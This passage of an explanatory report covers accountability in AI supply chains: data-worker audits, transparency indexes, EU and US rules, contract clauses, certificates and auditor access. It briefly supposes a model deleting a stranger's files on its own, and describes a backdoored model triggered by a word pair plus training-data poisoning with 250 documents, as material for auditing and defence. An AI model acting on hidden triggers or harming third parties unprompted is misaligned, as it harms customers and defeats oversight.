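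The unpaid work was worth only $700, but unfair rejections can also do lasting damage to workers' approval ratings. If a worker with 1,000 approved tasks and no rejections received 80 unfair rejections, their rating would fall to 1,000 / 1,080, or 92.6%. A worker with 100,000 approved tasks would still have 99.9% after the same 80 rejections. A developer that recruits by approval rating may therefore turn away careful newcomers.

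Workers' reviews can alert an auditor to complaints that a vendor leaves out, but some may be unfair, and workers with strong feelings are more likely to write them. Reviews also work best when workers know whom they are working for, and on newer platforms they often do not. In 2024, Turkopticon's organisers decided to support data workers on all platforms.

The Data Workers' Inquiry goes further by paying workers to investigate their own workplaces. Miceli, Dinika and colleagues explain the method in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research*. Twenty-five data workers from ten countries chose their own research questions and surveyed or interviewed colleagues between 2023 and 2025. They earned €35 an hour for 50 to 70 hours of work and produced 21 reports, films, comics and other pieces. Local lawyers checked each piece before publication.

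Three people who moderated Facebook and Instagram posts for Telus Digital in Germany made a podcast that named Telus and Meta. Secrecy agreements made this risky, so they used pseudonyms and distorted their voices. They also spoke German, because their accents in English might have identified them.

In *This is Capitalism* (August 2026), Luciana describes outsourced work for Apple in Spain, drawing on her own experience and interviews with colleagues. She reports impossible productivity targets and says her employer illegally pays workers differently according to the language market they serve.

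Workers may tell colleagues things they would never tell an auditor introduced by their manager. But the Inquiry recruited only people already involved in organising workers, partly because they would know how to handle the risks. Its reports can therefore reveal a problem a vendor has hidden, but they can't show how common it is. A developer could use them to decide what to look for in its own records.

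### What factory audits have taught

Clothing brands have audited their suppliers' factories for decades, with mixed results. On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. About three weeks earlier, the Italian company RINA had certified that the factory met SA8000, a labour standard that covers health and safety. RINA had left the inspection to a local subcontractor. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, which no auditor could have predicted. But barred windows and locked exits trapped many workers, and a careful inspector should have noticed the bars.

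What an audit finds can depend on who conducts it and who pays for it. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 factory audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited the factory before, when the supplier paid for the audit, and when the team was all male or had less training or experience. These are correlations, so they don't prove that changing the team or the payer would uncover more violations.

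An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives stronger evidence, though it concerned pollution. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues changed this for a randomly selected group of factories. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

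A developer could copy this arrangement by choosing and paying the auditor itself, changing auditors regularly and asking a second one to repeat some of the checks. The developer would still have a conflict of interest, because bad findings could delay its next model. It could reduce that conflict by agreeing beforehand to publish a summary.

Data vendors, like factories, compete on price and pass work to subcontractors, and workers in both industries may lose their jobs if a client leaves. Managers usually know an audit is coming. Fairwork depended on Appen and Tinkogroup for access, and Tinkogroup adopted several of its new policies only after seeing a provisional score.

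Remote work is different because there may be no building to inspect. An auditor can't walk through a thousand homes or notice that a stranger is using someone's account, and a person who has rented an account is unlikely to admit it in a survey. But software can record every task and login, so a developer can check closure times for all former workers, while a factory auditor usually has only a sample of paper records and a short visit. Workers can still distort digital records, as Marites did, so the auditor needs to compare them with confidential interviews.

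Nobody seems to have tested whether labour audits lead to fewer leaks or better labels at data vendors. The changes at Appen and Tinkogroup show that companies respond to an audit, but Fairwork did not measure their effect on security. A developer could measure it by auditing a random selection of its projects first, then comparing label errors and late account closures on those projects with those on projects not yet audited.

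### Protecting workers and clients

A confidential reporting line helps both workers and the developer. It lets a worker warn the developer about a bad guideline, a leaked picture or unpaid hours without going through the manager who assigns the tasks. The developer or an independent organisation should run it, since workers who fear their vendor won't trust a line the vendor controls. In a small team, the details of a report may reveal who made it, so the developer could present the correction as the result of its own routine review.

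The secrecy agreement has to let workers report problems. Under Fairwork's principles, such agreements must not stop workers from reporting health and safety concerns, seeking support or organising. A developer should also allow them to report security problems and faulty instructions, or a worker could break the agreement by reporting a leak.

With stable contracts, a vendor has to open and close fewer accounts. People with secure jobs also have more to lose by selling an account. But the vendor has to pay them even when work is scarce. Appen instead puts workers on unpaid "mandatory time off" when a project ends or shrinks, and Marites has spent months on it. A vendor that does this should suspend workers' access to client data while they wait, but still let them see their payslips and use the reporting line.

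A worker who can open only the current task has less to leak, so the vendor has less reason to watch the worker's screen.

Screen recordings, keystroke logs and repeated face checks reduce workers' privacy to protect the client's security. The complaints about Outlier say that workers got no explanation for the repeated checks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Before requiring such a check, a developer should be able to name the attack it would detect and explain why limiting workers' access wouldn't be enough.

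In November 2024, Appen switched off screen monitoring for everyone except people who reviewed explicit material from home. By March 2025, after discussions with Fairwork, it had stopped using the monitoring software altogether. Tinkogroup now lets workers refuse data collection that isn't essential to the job, without penalty, but this will protect them only if the company doesn't classify most of its monitoring as essential. Workers on Outlier have no such protection if they refuse screen recording.

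## What do disclosure rules, contracts and certificates secure for the customer?

The insurer can ask its suppliers who labelled the hospital letters or how long they keep a claim, but they often don't have to answer. It can read whatever they choose to publish, or use a law or a contract to get more information. It can also rely on an outside auditor's report, but how reliable that report is depends on how much access the auditor had.

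### What developers choose to publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers make public about their main general-purpose models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 criteria worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model ("upstream" data, labour and computing power), 30 the model itself, and 36 its distribution and use. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six. Two researchers scored each criterion separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores.

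Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average company score of 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The 2024 and 2025 averages aren't directly comparable, because 55 of the criteria were new and only nine had stayed the same. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, and companies that write their own reports tend to score about twice as high as those that don't. But some of the decline is real, since OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 and stopped doing so in 2025, leaving customers without the name of a fourth party.

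Training data remains one of the areas about which companies disclose least. On average, they met 15% of the criteria on the size, languages, subjects and accessibility of their data, with eight companies meeting none, and 31% of the criteria on how they had acquired it. Three of the acquisition criteria concern data made by people and cover its main sources, the instructions to workers, and the workers' pay, location and legal protections. IBM met all three, and Midjourney, Mistral and xAI met none. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) had already listed data labour among the subjects on which most developers stayed silent.

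Developers earn points for disclosure, which isn't the same as good practice. A developer can earn a point by admitting that it lacks a piece of information and naming the company that has it. Such an answer would still help the insurer, which could add that company to its map of suppliers.

Some of the gaps directly affect security. At least six developers published no protocol for numbering and retiring versions of their models. Amazon promised in 2024 to tell customers about new versions of its Titan models and give them time to move, but in 2025 it disclosed no such protocol for their successors. Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI did not explain in their privacy policies whether deleting a user's data also removes it from the training data.

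Voluntary commitments can also be withdrawn. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models came close to certain dangers. It graded nine companies between B+ and D- for sharing information, but mainly information about safety, so we can't tell from these grades whether broader transparency has recovered since 2025.

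### Are the reasons for secrecy good ones?

Trade secrecy is the most common reason for withholding information. Anthropic gave the same answer for 27 of the 100 criteria, that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected its competitive position. IBM, however, met all 34 upstream criteria and still sells its models. IBM's example doesn't fully refute the argument, because IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and a laboratory that spends far more has more to protect. The argument is much weaker for the facts the insurer needs most, because a rival would learn very little about building a model from how long a vendor keeps claims or which subcontractors can read them.

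Google also gave security as a reason, because details of its training data could help somebody poison it. This is plausible, since 250 poisoned documents were enough in experiments by Souly and colleagues, and knowing which websites to target would help an attacker. But security doesn't justify hiding what data workers earn. Some disclosure about security seems fairly safe. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues think this level of detail reduces security little, if at all.

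Companies rarely cite legal risk as a reason for withholding information, but Wan and colleagues believe it matters. Copyright owners are suing several developers over training data, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one case. Publishing known risks could likewise help an injured customer sue. Silence may be sensible for the developer, but the facts that would help someone sue are often the ones a customer needs before buying.

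None of these pressures explains why similar companies disclose such different amounts. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences mainly to how much each company cares about transparency. Business customers may also prompt more disclosure by asking harder questions, since the four developers that sell mainly to businesses met about five times as many upstream criteria as the others. But four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39 overall.

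### What the EU's AI Act makes developers pass on

Under the AI Act, the insurer is a "deployer", a business that uses an AI system. The software firm is the provider of that system, and the model developer is the provider of a general-purpose model.

Article 53 requires the developer to give documentation to firms that build its model into their own systems. The documentation must explain the model's abilities and limits, and cover details such as its architecture, accepted inputs, permitted uses, and the type and origin of its training data. The developer must also publish a summary of the training content. Neither document has to identify the data vendors' workers or describe their working conditions.

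The software firm can therefore demand documentation that the insurer can't. The insurer needs a contract that obliges the software firm to pass it on. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to supply this documentation unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. So the insurer's open-weight backup model may come with little more than the public summary.

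These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply, and its signatories promise to answer downstream firms' further questions, normally within 14 days. When Wan and colleagues published the Index, seven of the 13 companies had signed the whole code and xAI had signed part of it. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were among those that had not signed, though they still have to obey the Act. Wan and colleagues expect the compulsory summaries to make training data less secret. (One of them also helped to write the code.)

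Article 25 goes further, but only for "high-risk" systems. The provider of such a system must have a written agreement with the firms that supply its parts, setting out the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. The high-risk list includes pricing life or health insurance for individuals but not summarising car accident claims, so Article 25 would probably not help the insurer in our example. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as insurance pricing.

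### What DORA asks of banks and insurers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It covers technology suppliers in general, including those that sell AI.

The insurer has to keep a register of its technology contracts and remains fully responsible for whatever it outsources. Each contract must state where the supplier processes data and require the supplier to help during an incident. If the service supports a "critical or important" function, as claims handling plausibly does, the contract must also include rights to inspect and audit the supplier, a duty to report developments that could seriously affect the service, and an exit plan. The insurer must also assess the risks of long chains of subcontractors.

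DORA puts most of this burden on the customer. The insurer may not sign a contract without these terms, but an ordinary vendor may refuse them if it is willing to lose the sale. The rule can still help a small insurer, because a vendor that wants any financial customers in the EU has a reason to offer the terms to all of them.

European authorities directly supervise only the suppliers they designate as critical to the financial system. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist AI laboratory. The authorities can demand information from these suppliers, inspect them, and fine those that don't cooperate up to 1% of their average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay.

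In research funded by Microsoft, itself a large supplier, Reed and colleagues argue that regulators should go further and divide responsibility according to what each supplier contributed, knew and could have prevented. The regulated firm would remain primarily responsible. This would be fairer, since a regulator can now hold the insurer to account for a fault that only the developer could have discovered. It would also make cases slower, because somebody would have to establish what each company knew.

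### The position in the United States

No general federal law gives an American customer the right to know which model, data or subcontractors are behind an AI service. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. The summaries must describe the types of labels used, but they don't have to describe the people who applied them. Another California law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, which doesn't have to pass the reports on to customers.

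Existing laws help in some cases. Every US state requires companies to notify people after certain leaks of personal data. In January 2024, staff of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, warned firms selling access to models that breaking a promise about customers' data could be illegal. The warning gives vendors a reason to keep such promises, but it doesn't encourage them to promise anything in the first place.

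As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If a model deleted a stranger's files on its own, the victim might be able to claim from the developer. It is less clear whether the developer would be liable if a thief used a stolen key to read hospital letters. Liability could encourage developers to fix faults that customers can't see, but the victim would still have to show which model had acted, perhaps using records that only the suppliers hold. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

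New York City's Local Law 144 puts the whole duty on the customer. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, point out that the law places no duties on vendors, which can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. They cite a study in which only 5% of employers had posted the required report. The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law, because an employer can decide that its tool isn't covered.

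Sharma and Molamohammadi's review of research and regulation concerns bias, but the division of responsibility among suppliers also affects security. A program that reads CVs may treat people fairly when tested alone, yet contribute to discrimination once an employer connects it to another vendor's ranking program and sets a cut-off score. Each company can believe it has complied. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single company could see enough to audit the whole system, even if all of them cooperated. The accountability horizon, the limit of what each company knows about the others, leads to a similar conclusion. But if all the suppliers cooperated, they could give one auditor access to the assembled system, which is roughly what the two researchers propose.

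### Five clauses worth arguing over

A contract can fill many of the gaps in the law if its wording is specific enough to enforce. The numbers below are examples that an insurer might propose.

| Subject | Wording that promises little | Wording that the insurer could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rights | "Reports available on request" | One audit a year and another after any breach, including logs and retention settings |
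| Subcontractors | "We may use trusted partners" | A list of names, 30 days' notice of changes, and a right to leave without penalty |
| Retention | "As long as necessary" | Deletion from logs after one day and from backups after 30 |
| Model changes | "We may improve the service at any time" | A named version, with 60 days to test its replacement |
| Breaches | "Notice after confirmation" | Notice within 24 hours of a suspected breach, with a list of exposed keys |

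The clause on model changes has to cover settings as well as versions, since lowering the default amount of reasoning can make the answers worse even if the model stays the same. The clause can reasonably exempt urgent security fixes, as long as the vendor reports them straight away.

For breaches, the insurer needs to count every company between itself and the intruder. Suppose each contract allows 72 hours to pass on a warning. If somebody breaks into the cloud company, the news has to travel through the inference provider, the gateway and the software firm before it reaches the insurer. That makes four warnings, which could take

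4 × 72 = 288 hours, or 12 days

without anyone breaking a contract. A 24-hour limit would cut this to four days, and a duty to warn the insurer directly would cut it to one. Notion waited at least nine days for its first notice from a single supplier. DORA gives the insurer no more than 24 hours to report a major incident after becoming aware of it, but that clock doesn't start until somebody tells the insurer.

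The GDPR already provides part of this protection for personal data. A company that processes such data for a customer must get permission to use subcontractors, allow audits, and report a breach "without undue delay". The GDPR covers the hospital letter, but probably not the software firm's secret instructions to the model, because they contain no personal data.

A vendor can break a contractual promise. Fireworks had reportedly promised Notion that it would keep no data, but thieves still found chats to steal. The customer can then seek compensation, which may be small, because standard terms often limit a vendor's liability to the fees paid over the previous 12 months. If the insurer pays €20,000 a year and the inference provider loses 60,000 insurance claims, the limit is about 33 cents per claim. A separate, higher limit for data breaches may therefore be worth more to the insurer than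 another promise of good security.

### Why small customers seldom win them

A large vendor has more power than a small customer, and a special contract also costs the vendor money every year. The vendor's lawyers have to negotiate the terms, and its engineers have to remember that one customer's logs expire sooner than everyone else's.

Some refusals to allow inspections are also reasonable. If 10,000 Fireworks customers each inspected the company for one day a year, it would receive 40 inspections every working day, and the visitors could become a security risk themselves. Several customers can instead hire one auditor and share the findings. DORA's detailed rules allow such pooled audits, which are probably the best option for a regional insurer.

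The problem is worse for a customer whose suppliers are all in other countries. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) counted fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of working AI systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia in the past decade, although researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. A government may host none of the computers, hold none of the documents, and account for a tiny share of the vendor's sales. Even Amnesty International was refused access when it tried to audit a system used by the Indian state of Telangana, and it published its method instead.

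Galdon Clavell and Magaard propose that development banks, aid agencies and foundations, which finance much of the AI in these regions, make independent evaluation a condition of funding. Every audit and assessment they describe from their own work took place because a funder asked for it. They work for Eticas, which carries out such audits, so they have an interest in more of them, but their record shows that vendors allow scrutiny when a funder insists. The insurer could try something similar by buying through a trade association or a large cloud company that has already negotiated better terms.

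### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001

Vendors that refuse individual audits usually offer a report or certificate instead. For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountancy firm examines a vendor's controls under criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report always covers security, and the vendor chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether the system processes data completely and accurately). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months, which makes it much more useful.

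A Type 2 report can show whether the vendor closed former employees' accounts on time, at least in the sample that the auditor checked. It normally won't show which model answered a claim, whether the weights contain a backdoor, or how carefully anybody labelled the training data. The insurer should read three parts before the auditor's overall opinion:

- The description of the system shows which products the report covers. A vendor can have an excellent report on its main service and leave out the evaluation jobs where customers store their keys.
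- The section on subcontractors shows whether the auditor examined them or "carved them out". A carved-out cloud company needs a report of its own.
- The list of exceptions shows which controls failed. A vendor can get a favourable opinion despite several failures.

The period a report covers also matters. If a report covers 2025 and the insurer reads it in October 2026, it contains nothing about the past nine months.

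ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The certifying body checks that a company has assigned responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its AI, manages its data and suppliers, and corrects problems. It returns for a shorter check each year and a full one every three years. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that the certificate covers an organisation's processes and documents, not how any AI system behaves. The developer whose guidelines confused two spinal injuries could have held a certificate if it had a proper procedure for writing guidelines.

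The certificate is still useful, since a vendor without any procedure for supplier risk is unlikely to manage it well. The insurer can also ask to see the document in which the vendor lists the controls it has adopted and explains any it left out. DORA's detailed rules sensibly let a financial firm use certificates and the vendor's own audit reports, but for critical or important functions the firm may not rely on these alone over time.

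### What the auditor is able to see

In 2024, Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an audit's value depends heavily on what the auditor can access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and internal calculations. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to records such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

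| Access | What an auditor could learn about the claims service | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | How often summaries of test claims are wrong | Rare triggers, and where the claims go afterwards |
| Weights | Signs of hidden behaviour, and how easily further training undoes the safeguards | Who labelled the data, and who holds the keys |
| Internal records | Retention settings, labelling guidelines, late account closures | Anything that nobody recorded |

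Checking a model's outputs may not be enough to find a backdoor. Suppose a model approves any invoice that contains a certain pair of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 50,000² = 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and trying them all at a tenth of a cent per query would cost €2.5 million. An auditor with the model's weights can calculate how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output, and concentrate on the phrases most likely to be the trigger. This makes the search much faster, though it can still miss a well-hidden trigger.

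Developers worry that auditors would leak the weights. Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor doesn't need a copy. The auditor can run approved calculations through a special interface, or work on a secure machine at the developer's offices. These arrangements cost money, and an auditor who depends on the developer's interface has to trust that it connects to the right model.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard seem to disagree about the weights, since in their experience evaluation mostly requires "not access to model weights but attention to outcomes". One of their cases is a Latin American system that scores 3.9 million children for risk. Its developers advertised a score of 0.94, meaning that 94% of the time the model would rank a child whom the authorities later separated from their family above a child who was not separated. The auditors compared predictions with outcomes and found that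 the system's alerts missed about a quarter of the separated children. About 3 in 1,000 children were separated, so among 100,000 children the alerts would catch 219 cases and miss 81.

But the auditors could not have learned everything from outcomes alone. They needed records and data from inside the project to find that the developers had considered five possible things to predict and chosen the easiest, and that the model was scoring 16- and 17-year-olds although its training data had excluded them. The two positions are fairly compatible once the question is specific. Outcomes can show whether the insurer's summaries are accurate and weights can help find a backdoor, but only records can show how long a gateway keeps hospital letters.

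In the Transparency Index, just five of the 13 companies named the outside parties they had hired to assess their models' risks, and only IBM published enough for others to repeat its own risk tests. More recent proposals try to set standards for outside access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, describes four levels of assurance, from a short examination with limited access to continuous checks that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues ask developers to promise not to sue or ban outside researchers who test models in good faith. An insurer that wants to test a vendor's model with doctored invoices should first get a similar promise in writing, because some terms of service forbid that kind of testing.

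Audit access is of little use to a customer who never sees the findings. The auditors of the child-risk system delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recommend writing publication into the contract before there are any findings to suppress. A vendor may reasonably refuse to publish details of a security flaw it hasn't fixed, so the insurer could ask for a confidential copy of the report at once and a public summary after a fixed time, such as 90 days.
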